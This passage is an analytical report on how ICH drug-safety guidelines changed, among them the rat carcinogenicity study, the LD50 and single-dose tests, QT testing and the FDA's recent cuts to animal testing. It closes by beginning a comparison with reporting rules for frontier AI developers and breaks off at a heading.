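The extra caution had little obvious benefit. Seven of the 12 drugs that divided the regulators caused no tumours in the two-year study, the same number as among the 12 that they had unanimously cleared. The worst miss, case 122, was in the unanimous group. But a prostate cancer drug that had divided the regulators caused tumours in several organs, including two types that the sponsor had not predicted, and some regulators concluded afterwards that "uncertain" would have been the better category. With only 12 drugs in each group, the comparison is only weak evidence that unanimity was a poor filter.

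Regulators who wanted a study usually judged it useful afterwards, whether it found tumours and confirmed their doubts or found none and settled them. By that standard almost any study is worth doing once somebody has doubts, so these judgments are weak evidence of a study's value. A better test would be whether the result changed a label, a dose or a decision to approve the drug.

At first the regulators recorded one agreed category for each drug, even if they had not all agreed, and eight of the 45 cases come from that period. Two of the eight, a migraine drug and an antiviral, are among the 12 "unanimous" cases. In five others, every regulator is recorded as rejecting the sponsor's argument, but one or two may have accepted it. If the regulators disagreed in all seven cases, the unanimous share would fall to 22 per cent (10 of 45) and the share with at least one regulator in favour would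 rise to 64 per cent (29 of 45).

The number of regulators also changed. The EMA, the FDA and Japan's regulator judged all 49 assessments. Health Canada joined in 2015 and judged 41, and Swissmedic joined in 2016 and judged 23. In more than half the cases, therefore, "unanimous" means three or four regulators, not five. Adding regulators to those cases could not have raised the unanimous share or lowered the share with at least one in favour. Given both caveats, the true gap may be wider than the one between 27 and 53 per cent.

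The 27 per cent figure may not be a good forecast for all medicines. ICH told sponsors that it particularly wanted cases in which they thought the study unnecessary, so the sample probably contains too many of them. But several assessments failed because they lacked information that the sponsor could have supplied if the regulator had been able to ask for it in the normal way. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

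### Where the ten years went

ICH's governing committee endorsed a concept paper for the revision in June 2012 (Eglovitch, 2021, *To speed drug development, ICH proposes reducing rat carcinogenicity testing*). The Assembly's regulators adopted the resulting addendum, S1B(R1), on 4 August 2022.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the study and taking public comments | June 2012 to August 2013 | 14 months |
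| Collecting sponsors' assessments | August 2013 to December 2017 | 52 months |
| Waiting for the last rat studies and reviewing results | January 2018 to December 2020 | 36 months |
| Drafting, consultation and adoption | January 2021 to August 2022 | 19 months |

On this count, gathering evidence took 88 of about 121 months, almost three-quarters, and negotiation took the rest. The stages overlapped a little because the regulators began outlining the new criteria in spring 2020. They published a draft in May 2021, less than five months after the deadline for the last rat reports, which is quick by ICH's standards.

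But some of the time spent gathering evidence was lost because sponsors did not act together. The FDA had expected to collect about 50 assessments in two years. After 25 months there were only 25, about a third of the number of rat study protocols it had received in that time (Brennan 2016, *On Eliminating Two-Year Rat Carcinogenicity Studies for Pharma*). ICH extended the deadline by two years. If every sponsor had taken part, 50 assessments would have arrived in about 17 months.

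Sponsors had little reason to volunteer. Writing an assessment took work, and regulators granted no waivers during the study, so every participant still had to pay for its two-year rat test. ICH had little choice, because each waiver would have removed the result needed to check a prediction. Every company stood to gain from the new guideline whether or not it contributed, and most left the work to others.

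Collecting assessments took 28 months longer than planned. Together with the 33 months of planning and negotiation, that delay makes up about half of the decade. Attributing all of this time to the difficulty of coordinating organisations gives the upper end of a reasonable estimate, since any rule change needs some drafting and consultation, even in one country.

The FDA's 75 protocols in 25 months work out to 36 a year. If 27 per cent of those studies were avoidable, each year of delay led sponsors to run roughly ten unnecessary studies, using some 6,000 rats. Most of these studies ran alongside clinical trials, so the delay probably did more to waste money and animals than to keep medicines from patients.

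### Use since 2022

Regulators in Switzerland, the United States and the EU put the addendum into effect quickly. Swissmedic did so on the day it was adopted and the FDA on 2 November 2022, according to ALTEX, a journal on alternatives to animal experiments. The addendum took effect in the EU on 16 March 2023. Australia's regulator consulted in 2023 on adopting the European version of the ICH text. As of 2026, the FDA's *CDER Streamlined Nonclinical Studies and Acceptable New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)* lists a weight-of-evidence assessment as a possible substitute for the two-year rat study.

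The addendum removes less testing than its description suggests, because the recommended plan still includes a mouse study even if the sponsor skips the two-year rat study. A former FDA member of the expert group told Lhasa Limited that the agency had also agreed to drop a two-year mouse study for some drugs. Those drugs were already considered likely to cause cancer in people, so another rodent study would not have changed the conclusion.

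Regulators seem to agree more often now than they did in the prospective study. They agreed in 91 per cent of the 22 shared cases up to 2024, compared with unanimous agreement in 28 of 45 cases (62 per cent) in the prospective study, counting every category. Part of the improvement may be real, since reviewers now have written criteria and worked examples. But two regulators will agree more often than five, and sponsors can now choose which drugs to argue for. The 22 cases also include an unknown number in which the regulators agreed that the sponsor should run the study.

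According to ACT's webinar, the FDA has agreed with sponsors about as often as the prospective study led it to expect, although submissions have varied in quality. Toxicologists from companies and consultancies have tried to make that quality more consistent. In *Developing a pragmatic consensus procedure supporting the ICH S1B(R1) weight of evidence*, Bassan, Steigerwalt and colleagues (2024) propose a standard way to collect, weigh and report the evidence. They also recommend writing the weight-of-evidence assessment even if the rat study goes ahead, because it can explain a drug's risks better than the rat results alone.

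None of this shows how many rat studies sponsors have avoided. The 2024 survey found low use of the addendum, but this is weak evidence because the addendum was only two years old. Vahle and colleagues expected companies and regulators to be cautious at first.

### Lock-in or prudence

Before 2010, the rat study does not meet the first test for lock-in, because the parties knew it had serious weaknesses but did not know of a better alternative. The evidence for an alternative was in company archives all along, and thirteen companies took until 2011 to pool it. The industry can fairly be criticized for that delay, but nobody at the time could have known what the pooled data would show.

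After 2011 there was a promising candidate to replace the rat study, and ICH already allowed weight-of-evidence assessments of cancer risk for biotechnology medicines such as antibodies. Switching alone was clearly costly, since a sponsor excused by one regulator would still have had to pay for the rat study to satisfy the others. The third test is whether the delay came from the need to move together or from missing evidence, and both contributed. Most of the time went on gathering evidence that regulators lacked, but slow participation and negotiation account for several years.

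The main evidence for prudence is case 122. If ICH had adopted the 2011 criteria at once, a sponsor could have skipped the study that revealed those uterine cancers, and the criteria would still have lacked a clear warning about the weight of reproductive organs. Cancers caused by a medicine can take years to appear in patients, and doctors may never connect them with the drug. Regulators therefore had good reason to test the method on new drugs before relying on it.

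The rat study also "continued to provide value" for a significant number of drug programmes, according to the final status report, *The ICH S1 Regulatory Testing Paradigm of Carcinogenicity in rats* (van der Laan, Bourcier and colleagues, 2021). One cancer drug, which the sponsor and regulators had all called uncertain, caused intestinal cancers in rats at less than 0.4 times the exposure in patients. If regulators had abolished the study for all drugs in 2012, they would have missed this result.

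Caution explains only part of the delay. A study with the same design and full participation could have been just as careful and finished at least two years sooner. The experts could also have acted on their interim results. By November 2018 they had reviewed 28 of the eventual 45 cases and found no clear failure, but they waited until they had at least 20 cases in categories 3a and 3b. Case 122 makes the wait easier to defend, because either its results arrived after that review or the experts came to take them more seriously.

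Since 2022, evidence has not been the main obstacle to skipping the rat study, at least for drugs that clearly meet the criteria. If sponsors of such drugs still run the study because one important market might insist on it, that would meet all three tests for lock-in. Finding out would require counting the sponsors that had a strong case for skipping the study but ran it anyway. Regulators cannot easily count them, because a sponsor that chooses to run the study does not have to submit an assessment.

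## Guidelines that changed sooner, and why

ICH took ten years to make the two-year rat study optional, but it has dropped or changed other tests faster. Any general claim about lock-in must also account for those cases.

### The lethal-dose test

The classical LD50 test, which used single doses in large groups of animals to calculate a lethal dose, was an obvious target for campaigners against animal testing. The FDA stopped requiring it in 1988, and the ICH parties abandoned it at their first conference in 1991. A chapter in van der Laan and DeGeorge's handbook calls this a "quick win". Companies already ran small studies to find suitable doses for longer studies, and a small study with rising doses and detailed observation could replace the LD50.

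Some of the disagreement came from a translation error. Japanese toxicologists had one term for a dose with no effect and another for a dose with no toxic effect, and a mistranslation gave Western toxicologists a false impression of what Japan wanted. The Japanese side then introduced a third term that meant the same as one of the first two, which added to the confusion.

The 1991 agreement ended the LD50 calculation but kept the single-dose study. FDA's *Single Dose Acute Toxicity Testing for Pharmaceuticals* (1996) still called such studies "usually necessary", though it accepted groups as small as three to five rodents of each sex per dose. M3, the ICH guideline on the timing of nonclinical studies, recommended testing acute toxicity in two mammalian species before the first human dose. The revised version, ICH's *Non-Clinical Safety Studies for the Conduct of Human Clinical Trials for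 Pharmaceuticals* (2000), kept that recommendation.

ICH removed the requirement for single-dose acute toxicity tests in 2009, three years after deciding to revise M3. The evidence came from AstraZeneca and 17 other companies, which pooled their data in a project led by NC3Rs, a British centre that works to reduce animal use in research. According to NC3Rs' *Single dose acute toxicity studies*, the data showed that the test was of little use for finding which organs a drug harms or for setting doses in later studies. A survey of poison centres and discussions with regulators showed that neither group used the results for treating overdoses, although another argument for the test had been that it should be done in case doctors needed them for that purpose. EMA withdrew its own guideline on single-dose studies in June 2010.

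Companies took longer to stop. The share of UK applications for first human trials that included the test was:

| 2007 | 2011 | 2012 | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 58% | 19% | 8% | 0% |

Many of the 2011 applications probably contained studies that companies had finished before the guideline changed. That explanation is less convincing for 2014, when a few companies were still submitting a test that could use up to 100 rodents per drug.

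How much of the 18 years between the two decisions counts as lock-in depends on when a better alternative was known. It was at least partly known by 1996, when the FDA issued guidance that Van der Laan and DeGeorge describe as essentially what ICH later adopted. That description overstates the similarity, because the FDA still expected acute studies for most drugs and mentioned dose-finding data as a substitute only for non-rodents. The evidence for going further was in company files, and as with the rat study, companies took years to compile it.

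### Heart rhythm

Several drugs came off the market in the 1990s and 2000s because they could cause torsades de pointes, a heart rhythm disturbance that can be fatal. The main warning sign is a longer QT interval, the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and then recover electrically, as measured on an electrocardiogram (ECG). Drugs that lengthen it usually do so by blocking hERG, a channel that carries potassium out of heart cells.

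ICH finalized two guidelines on this risk in May 2005, S7B for tests in cells and animals and E14 for tests in people. E14 made the thorough QT study standard for most new drugs. As *FDA's insights* explains, healthy volunteers take the drug, and the sponsor has to rule out an average 10-millisecond increase in the QT interval compared with a placebo. The study also includes a drug known to lengthen the interval, to show that the measurements are sensitive enough. *QT Assessment in Early Drug Development* puts the cost of a study at $1 million to $4 million.

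According to *25 years of applying the 3Rs principles in safety pharmacology*, hERG screening "effectively eliminated" the risk of approving a drug that could cause torsades. But the screening also raised many false alarms, because a drug that blocks hERG may also affect other channels in ways that cancel out the danger. FDA scientists write in *New science, drug regulation, and emergent public health issues* that companies sometimes abandoned drugs unnecessarily. Good laboratory results didn't help sponsors much, because E14 originally treated the human study as independent of the S7B tests.

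In 2013, regulators, companies and academics started the Comprehensive in vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA) project to distinguish dangerous drugs from harmless hERG blockers. Researchers measure a drug's effect on several human heart ion channels and feed the results into a computer model of a heart cell. Around the same time, a Japanese project worked on heart cells grown from stem cells.

ICH changed the human test without waiting for these projects. It added answers to E14 in 2012 and 2014, and in December 2015 it revised one of them to let sponsors replace the thorough QT study with an analysis of early trials. In those trials, sponsors measure the drug's concentration in volunteers' blood alongside their ECGs, then model how the QT interval changes as the concentration rises. *The Challenges of Predicting Drug-Induced QTc Prolongation in Humans* notes that this was allowed only "under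 tightened conditions", but it meant some sponsors no longer needed a separate study.

The laboratory side took longer to change. According to EMA's *ICH guideline E14/S7B* (2022) and ICH training slides, ICH wrote a concept paper in November 2018 and adopted a joint set of questions and answers on both guidelines on 21 February 2022. If a drug neither blocks hERG nor lengthens the QT interval in animals, the sponsor can now use this "double negative" to support its analysis of early trials. The document also gives principles for judging computer models like CiPA's. FDA (2026) lists a further revision, which the Assembly approved on 20 August 2026.

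The 2022 question-and-answer document changed which human study a sponsor had to run, although such documents formally only interpret a guideline and the original text of S7B still dates from 2005. This lighter procedure can therefore do more than clarify existing rules, but it was not especially quick. The document took 39 months from concept paper to adoption, compared with 33 months of planning and negotiation for the rat study.

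### Reproductive toxicity

In 2020, ICH finished revising its reproductive toxicity guideline, S5(R3), to allow other methods to delay or replace some of the embryo studies in rats and rabbits. A draft was out by December 2017, when the FDA described the work in its plan for new toxicology methods (Brennan, 2017, *FDA Unveils Six-Part Toxicology Roadmap to Expand Predictive Capabilities*).

S5(R3) sets conditions for alternative methods but does not recommend a specific one. Brown explains that an alternative must give at least as much confidence in human safety as the existing approach, and that ICH expects sponsors to combine several tests. Sponsors can use alternatives only in limited circumstances, for example when other evidence already suggests that the drug will harm an embryo, or when the drug is too toxic for animals to receive a relevant dose.

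An annex lists reference compounds for checking a new method, including 29 that cause malformations or kill embryos but only three that were clearly harmless in animals. A method that classified all 32 correctly could still miss up to about 10 per cent of harmful drugs and wrongly flag up to 63 per cent of harmless ones (using one-sided 95 per cent confidence limits and treating the compounds as a random sample). Sponsors can add other compounds if they justify the choice, and they would need many more harmless ones to show that a method does not wrongly flag too many harmless drugs.

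Outside the United States, sponsors can also use a qualified alternative, together with a preliminary animal study in a second species, to include up to 150 women who could become pregnant in trials of up to three months. US practice was already more permissive. According to the 2000 version of M3, such women could join early US trials without any reproduction studies if they took precautions such as pregnancy tests and reliable contraception.

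ICH can update the annex through its maintenance procedure without reopening the rest of S5, which is sensible while methods are still developing. But one regulator's acceptance of a method does not bind the others. ICH finished the text fairly quickly partly because it put off the hardest question, which methods are good enough.

### Nitrosamines

The nitrosamine case began as an emergency in 2018, when regulators found these chemicals in the sartans, a widely used group of blood-pressure drugs. Many nitrosamines cause cancer in animals, and they can form while a medicine is being made or stored. TGA safety alerts followed for metformin and ranitidine in 2019 and for several other medicines up to 2023.

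ICH already had a guideline on impurities that damage DNA, M7, but regulators acted on nitrosamines before it was amended. Australia published a limit of 26.5 nanograms a day for the nitrosamine NDEA in September 2019. EMA issued its first questions and answers the same year and finished a formal review in July 2020, according to EMA's *Questions and answers for marketing authorisation holders/applicants on the CHMP Opinion* (2020).

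ICH took up nitrosamine impurities only in June 2024, about six years after the first discoveries. Eglovitch (2024), in *ICH announces forthcoming documents on nitrosamine impurities, RWD*, reported plans for an addendum to M7 that would set acceptable daily intakes. According to an ICH statement quoted in *ICH M7 & Nitrosamines Impurities*, ICH is using its formal five-step procedure for guidance on how companies should assess and control the impurities, and its maintenance procedure for a common list of limits.

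GMP Publishing listed the addendum among the drafts that the Assembly endorsed in May 2025. That claim needs some caution because it comes from a trade summary and eleven months would be fast for ICH. The guideline that Swissmedic reported as final after the June 2026 Assembly was an annex on clinical trials, not the addendum. Meanwhile, regulators kept changing their own rules. EMA added substances to its list in March 2026, as *CMDh/EMA* (2026) reports. In May, Health Canada stopped asking companies to report every elevated level they found and kept the reporting requirement only for recalls, according to *An updated version of Health Canada's Guidance on nitrosamine impurities in medications* (2026).

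A regulator can add a new safeguard without anyone else's agreement. If Australia sets a limit, companies selling there have to meet it, whatever other countries do. A regulator that drops a requirement on its own usually achieves less, but Health Canada could relax its reporting rule because companies owed those reports only to it.

### What the faster cases have in common

The stability guideline Q1 gives some idea of ICH's normal pace outside safety testing. The first part, Q1A, dates from 1993 and was one of ICH's earliest guidelines, according to RAPS's *Convergence* (2025). Over the next three decades, guidance on stability spread across several documents. ICH's quality discussion group named the subject a top priority in November 2020, and RAPS reported that the eventual draft was five times as long as the 2003 version of Q1A it replaced. ICH adopted the final text in November 2026,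 six years after the group set that priority, even though this major rewrite didn't have to wait for a long animal experiment.

| Case | Start | Finish | Trigger | Effect on testing | Did one regulator move first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical lethal-dose test | 1990 | 1991 | Pressure over animal use | Less | Yes, the FDA in 1988 |
| Remaining single-dose study (M3) | 2006 | 2009 | Pooled company data | Less | Partly, the FDA in 1996 |
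| Heart rhythm (E14 and S7B) | 2013 (research), 2018 (ICH) | 2022 | False alarms and cost | Less for some drugs | None known |
| Reproductive toxicity (S5(R3)) | 2017 or earlier | 2020 | New methods and animal use | Potentially less | None known |
| Nitrosamines (M7 addendum) | 2024 | Not reported final by June 2026 | Contamination found in 2018 | More | Yes, several from 2019 |
| Two-year rat study (S1B(R1)) | 2012 | 2022 | Pooled company data | Less | No |
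| Stability (Q1), for comparison | 2020 | 2026 | Old, scattered guidance | Not a safety test | None known |

Public emergencies make individual regulators act quickly, but they did not speed up ICH. Emergencies also lead to more testing. The drug withdrawals before 2005 led to the heart-rhythm tests, and the contaminated sartans led to new limits and checks. No comparable event pushes regulators to drop a test, because excessive testing does not lead to recalls.

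Savings for industry also don't explain how quickly ICH changed these guidelines. The rat study uses at least five times as many animals as the single-dose test and runs far longer, but ICH took more than three times as long to change it.

A ready substitute seems to matter more. When ICH dropped the lethal-dose test and later the single-dose study, companies were already getting the same information from other studies. Early trials could likewise supply the data for the new QT analysis. The rat study also had a substitute based largely on existing data, but its mistakes would be much harder to notice. If a drug unexpectedly lengthens the QT interval, doctors can see it on an ECG in the next trial, whereas a cancer might go unnoticed for years. Regulators could therefore accept the changes to QT testing on less evidence.

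Change also seems to come sooner when there is no common text to replace. ICH abandoned the LD50 before it had a guideline on the subject, but after M3 recommended single-dose studies in 1997, ICH took twelve years to remove them. M7 and S10, the guideline on light-sensitive reactions, covered new topics and accepted non-animal methods from the beginning. A sponsor can complete an S10 assessment without an animal study, and under M7 the predictions of two computer programs can replace a laboratory test for an impurity. This fits the idea that an agreed text is hard to change, although ICH may simply have had better alternatives for these subjects.

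Seven cases are too few to separate these explanations, especially when several apply to the same case. The durations also depend heavily on the starting point. The heart-rhythm change took a little over three years from ICH's concept paper, but about nine from the start of the CiPA project, almost as long as the rat study. ICH also eventually changed something in every case here except the unfinished nitrosamine addendum. A fairer test would count from when someone first published a better alternative to each safety test, and would include the tests that ICH has never revised.

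## The move away from animal testing since 2022

Since 2022 the United States has tried to reduce animal testing without waiting for ICH to change its guidelines. The FDA is a founding member of ICH, and few global companies can ignore the US market. If the FDA cannot change how sponsors test drugs by acting alone, smaller regulators probably can't either.

### What Congress changed

Until December 2022, the main US drug law named animal tests among the evidence a sponsor had to submit before giving a new drug to people. The FDA Modernization Act 2.0, which Congress passed that month, changed the wording to "nonclinical tests", which covers cell tests, organs-on-chips and computer models as well as animal tests. According to FDA's April 2025 *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, Congress also removed a requirement for animal studies from applications for biosimilars,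 which are close copies of biological medicines already on sale.

The Act allows alternatives to animal testing but does not require them. The FDA still decides whether the evidence for a drug is good enough for a trial to begin, and it can still ask for an animal study. Fierce Biotech describes the Act as removing a longstanding requirement, while RAPS's *FDA drafts guidance on animal testing alternatives* describes it as confirming that sponsors can use other methods. Both descriptions are fair, because the old law did mention animals, but the FDA already accepted non-animal methods for some questions, such as whether a drug makes skin sensitive to light.

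The FDA's regulations continued to refer to animal tests. On 16 December 2025 the Senate passed a bill to correct this (Buntz, 2025, *Senate clears FDA Modernization Act 3.0*), and the House passed its version on 20 July 2026. On 21 September 2026 the FDA issued its own rule replacing "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests". The rule does not change the standard of evidence, according to FDA (2026). It takes effect on 4 February 2027 unless the FDA receives significant objections by 7 December 2026, according to the insurer Medmarc's blog post *FDA Moves Decisively on Alternatives to Animal Testing* (2026).

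On that schedule, the new wording will have taken more than four years to reach the regulations, even though no other country had to agree to it. Some delays that seem to result from international lock-in may therefore result from slow domestic rulemaking.

### Three months or six

The FDA chose to cut animal testing first for monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made proteins that attach to a chosen molecule in the body. Doctors use them against diseases from cancer to asthma. Monkeys are usually the only laboratory animals in which they work, so standard tests in rats and dogs reveal little.

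According to the FDA, a typical antibody programme uses 144 monkeys. Emulate, a company that sells organs-on-chips as an alternative, says monkeys can cost up to $50,000 each. The total is therefore at most $7.2 million, or about 1 per cent of the $650 million to $750 million that the FDA gives as the cost of developing an antibody. The months that a long study takes probably matter more to sponsors than the price of the animals.

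In the roadmap, the FDA proposed cutting the routine six-month monkey study to three months for antibodies that had raised no concerns in one-month studies and in tests with new approach methods. FDA's *Monoclonal Antibodies* (2025), a draft guidance document from that December, went further. It describes studies longer than three months in monkeys, dogs or other non-rodents as generally unnecessary if the sponsor adds a weight-of-evidence assessment. The sponsor can base that assessment on the target's role in the body, the shorter animal studies, early trials in people and experience with similar antibodies. Data from new approach methods are optional. The draft applies only to antibodies with a single target and excludes cancer medicines and antibodies that carry another drug.

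The corresponding ICH guideline is S6(R1), *Preclinical Safety Evaluation of Biotechnology-Derived Pharmaceuticals*, which dates from 1997 and gained an addendum in 2011. It describes a flexible, case-by-case approach, but the main animal study for medicines that patients take long term normally lasts six months.

| | S6(R1) | FDA draft |
|---|---|---|
| Long study for a medicine that patients take long term | Normally six months, in rodents or non-rodents | Normally no more than three months in non-rodents |
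| Who has to argue for a different length | A sponsor that wants a shorter study | Anyone who thinks a six-month study is necessary |
| Antibody works in both rodents and non-rodents | Normally two species for short studies; one may be enough for long studies | One rodent species may be enough for both |
| Antibody works in no ordinary laboratory species | Genetically modified animals or a similar protein; failing that, a study of up to two weeks may still be prudent | A weight-of-evidence assessment can replace animal toxicity studies |

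The FDA draft and S6(R1) differ mainly in what a sponsor has to justify. S6(R1) never made six months an absolute requirement, and regulators have sometimes approved medicines on shorter studies. NC3Rs (2023) also describes the guideline as flexible. The FDA can therefore present its draft as a supplement to S6(R1) rather than a departure from it. But a sponsor that takes a three-month study to another ICH regulator still has to explain why it is shorter than usual. The draft also sets no new limit on rodent studies, so it changes less for the minority of antibodies that work in rats or mice.

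The best evidence for the shorter study comes from a consortium of 14 drug companies, the Dutch medicines regulator and NC3Rs. Eleven companies shared data on 142 antibodies, according to NC3Rs' *Re-evaluating the need for mAb chronic toxicity studies*. For 71 per cent of them, the long study found no toxicity or nothing beyond what was found in the studies that supported the first human trial. For 13.5 per cent, or about 19 antibodies, it found something that might matter for patients or that changed trial design. The researchers considered the findings critical for 7 per cent, and companies stopped developing 2 per cent, or about three antibodies.

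These figures do not show whether three months is enough, because the consortium compared long studies with the earliest ones, and a three-month study would probably have revealed some of those 19 problems. The consortium concluded that three months was likely to be enough for some antibodies, whereas the FDA draft makes three months the general rule. A regulator that kept the six-month study for doubtful cases would have respectable evidence for doing so, as the FDA did when it defended longer dog studies in the 1990s.

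The FDA also argues that monkey studies can give false reassurance. In 2006 six healthy volunteers received TGN1412, an antibody that monkeys had tolerated at doses up to 500 times higher. Within minutes all six had a life-threatening immune reaction. The case is strong evidence that animal results can mislead, but it has little bearing on how long a study should last. Laboratories have since developed tests on human blood and immune cells to detect such reactions in advance, but the title of one paper that the FDA cites on TGN1412 calls whole-blood versions of the test "poorly predictive" of the reaction.

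The agency's broader statistic, that over 90 per cent of drugs that appear safe in animals are never approved, is less persuasive. Many of those drugs fail because they do not work, which a safety study cannot predict. The figure also leaves out drugs that sponsors abandoned because of animal results.

### The draft on new approach methods

Sponsors can shorten an animal study without replacing it, but they usually need another source of evidence to avoid animal testing altogether. In March 2026 the FDA published a draft on how sponsors can justify using a new method as that source. Under the draft, a sponsor has to define the decision that the method will inform, show that the method is relevant to human biology, describe its technical performance and show that it is good enough for its purpose.

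The FDA says this makes human-based methods the default. That seems too strong, since sponsors still have to justify using a new method but not the standard monkey study.

*Industry says FDA's guidance on animal testing alternatives needs work* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA received 118 comments on its draft guidance by the 19 May deadline. Trade groups and companies supported the aim but wanted to know what the FDA would accept. Genentech complained that the draft says in one passage that a method does not necessarily need validation, and in another that validation is critical. BIO, a biotechnology trade association, feared that this would discourage sponsors because so few methods have been fully validated. Because the FDA's centre for drugs issued the draft without its centre for biological products, companies developing cell and gene therapies could not tell whether the same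 principles would apply to them.

The antibody draft drew similar requests for detail. PhRMA and others wanted it to cover antibodies with more than one target and cancer medicines, as Craven (2026) reported in *Stakeholders ask FDA to expand guidance on streamlining testing*. The FDA met part of that request in May 2026 with another draft, *Oncology Pharmaceuticals* (2026).

Genentech raised the more serious problem that the FDA might accept a one-month or three-month study when trials begin, then decide that the study cannot support the longer trials in Phase 2 or Phase 3. Sponsors would go back to six-month studies to avoid having a trial halted. One regulator alone can therefore make sponsors fear a late demand if it leaves its later expectations unclear.

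The Humane World Action Fund, an animal-welfare group, thought the antibody draft was too weak. It objected that the FDA let sponsors decide whether to seek early advice, and it wanted the agency to publish targets for reducing the number of monkeys used.

Neither the antibody draft nor the March draft appears to be final as of early December 2026. The antibody draft is labeled "Not for Implementation", and the FDA says it will represent the agency's current thinking only when final. A cautious sponsor planning a long study this year has good reason to ask the FDA before relying on the draft.

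### Policies issued and animals saved

In its April 2026 progress report, the FDA marks the reduction of six-month monkey studies as "achieved". It has issued a policy, but the savings of hundreds of monkeys a year are a forecast. The agency had promised in its roadmap to regularly track changes in toxicity testing, including animal use and cost by species. A year later, it still listed a tracking system among its next steps.

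The other figures from the FDA also say little about how many animal studies sponsors have avoided:

| Reported result | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 93% of the new approach methods that sponsors submitted over 15 years were computer models (49%) or laboratory tests (44%) | The mix of methods, not how often they replaced an animal study |
| More than 16 active submissions to a programme that assesses new drug-development tools | Proposals under review |
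| First AI tool qualified for drug development | A way of scoring liver biopsies from patients in trials, which replaces no animal test |
| 25 published examples of new approach methods, as of September 2026 | Selected cases, with no total to compare them with |
| More than a million horseshoe crabs saved each year | A forecast that assumes manufacturers stop using crab blood |

Laboratories use a substance from horseshoe crab blood to check medicines for bacterial toxins. The FDA says its policy will save more than a million crabs, which is also its figure for the industry's annual harvest. But its updated guidance only makes it easier for manufacturers to switch to a synthetic substance. Elsewhere in the same document, the agency puts the annual harvest in the hundreds of thousands.

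The forecast for monkeys may also be too high. NC3Rs recommends the same number of animals per group for every length of study, so a sponsor that replaces a six-month study with a three-month one saves three months of dosing but few if any monkeys. It saves a full set of animals only if it had planned to run both studies, or if the FDA lets it skip the long one. The draft allows sponsors to skip the long study in several situations, such as when the animals' immune systems would neutralise the antibody and make further dosing pointless.

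### Harms that still lack a substitute

The FDA accepts that validated alternatives exist for only some kinds of harm. Sponsors can test for skin allergies and for impurities that damage DNA without animals, but they have no validated replacement for studies of developmental or chronic toxicity. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* that Yiting Lei and colleagues also include long-term cancer risk among the gaps. Lei and colleagues support the FDA's programme, which makes the gaps they identify more credible.

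The liver chip, one of the more advanced methods, keeps human liver cells alive in a small device with fluid flowing through it. In a validation study, it identified 87 per cent of the drugs that had caused liver injury in patients. Sponsors could use the chip to drop dangerous compounds early, but it missed about one harmful drug in eight and covers only one organ.

In its roadmap, the FDA aimed to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, between 2028 and 2030. For chronic and developmental toxicity, meeting that goal depends on methods that nobody has validated. Regulators elsewhere that keep those studies may be waiting for evidence, so their caution does not count as lock-in. The antibody draft is easier to defend because it relies on a shorter animal study and existing knowledge, not on a new technology.

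The FDA also suggested a randomized comparison of three-month and six-month animal testing, with and without AI predictions. Such a trial could give other regulators direct evidence on study length, but the agency did not list one among its first-year accomplishments.

### The other regulators

The FDA warns that guidance from one agency alone has limited impact because companies "must still satisfy the most conservative regulatory requirements in their target markets".

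The FDA cites a July 2025 workshop with the EMA, Japan's regulator, Australia's TGA and a German federal institute as evidence of international alignment. The participants compared strategies and discussed computer models. The FDA does not report that any of the others agreed to accept three-month antibody studies, so its term "global alignment" is generous.

EMA also plans to accept more new approach methods. A June 2026 conference session listed by DIA (2026) covered EMA's and the FDA's plans, as well as efforts to harmonize alternatives to standard animal studies through ICH. The UK regulator issued guidance in March 2026, the same month as the FDA's draft on new methods. If national documents like these differ in detail, a company selling worldwide will have to work out which is strictest.

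The clearest common position comes from the International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities (ICMRA), whose members include the FDA, EMA and the regulators of Japan and the United Kingdom. In a statement of 1 October 2026, ICMRA (2026) calls on companies and regulators to adopt alternatives as soon as possible, but in a "globally consistent" way. It favours revising existing ICH guidelines or writing new ones to state what regulators expect from non-animal methods.

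The coalition also agrees with the FDA on some points of substance. It notes that most regions already see no scientific reason for animal studies of generic drugs or biosimilars, and that the same may apply when a medicine's effect cannot occur in any animal species. It suggests that regulators could extend this approach to medicines that do work in animals. But it is much more cautious about timing, calling the complete elimination of animals from toxicity and cancer studies a "long-term goal" and citing patient safety as the reason for moving step by step.

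### Whether ICH will follow

The FDA has sometimes moved first and ICH has followed, as happened with the lethal-dose test and later the single-dose study. The FDA could have a similar influence now, because each three-month antibody study that a sponsor submits gives other regulators a case they can examine. ICMRA issued its statement eighteen months after the roadmap, which is consistent with FDA influence, though European and British regulators were already working on alternatives for their own reasons.

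However, S6(R1) has not changed, and Swissmedic mentioned no plan to revise it in its summary of the June 2026 Assembly. Under the current timetable, a proposal made this winter would reach the Assembly in spring 2027. If the revision took three years, as the removal of single-dose studies did, ICH would finish in 2030. The 2011 addendum to S6 took about 20 months just to get from public draft to final text. Until ICH revises S6(R1), a company that wants to sell an antibody in Europe and Japan has good reason to run the six-month study, and it will then submit the results to the FDA as well.

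The FDA's policy could still prevent some six-month studies in the meantime, because sponsors can postpone them instead of dropping them. In a hypothetical case where ten antibodies enter long US trials based on three-month studies, and five fail before their sponsors need approval anywhere else, those five never need a six-month study, even if no other regulator changes its rules. The benefit disappears if the trials also have sites in countries that require the longer study first, or if Genentech is right that the FDA might later reject the short study.

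The evidence on antibodies suggests lock-in but does not establish it. A plausible alternative has been public since the consortium published its data in 2023, and the FDA has itself confirmed that one regulator switching alone brings limited benefits. But the other regulators may not only be waiting for one another. They could reasonably want to know how many of the late findings a three-month study would have caught.

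The companies in the consortium could probably answer that question from their own files. Another question is whether a founding member can change the standard by itself. The FDA could answer it by publishing the share of new antibody applications that include a six-month monkey study, much as NC3Rs did for single-dose tests in Britain. A sharp fall in that share while S6(R1) stays the same would show that one member can, whereas little change would show that sponsors are still testing for the other markets.

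## Whether AI reporting rules are becoming a fixed template

Drug regulators are trying to loosen standards they agreed on decades ago. The main reporting rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, date only from 2024 to 2026, and New York's doesn't take effect until January 2027. Most of these rules call for the same two documents. In a safety framework, a developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models in general. In a model report, which developers often call a system card, it describes the tests and safeguards for one model.

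### What developers write and who receives it

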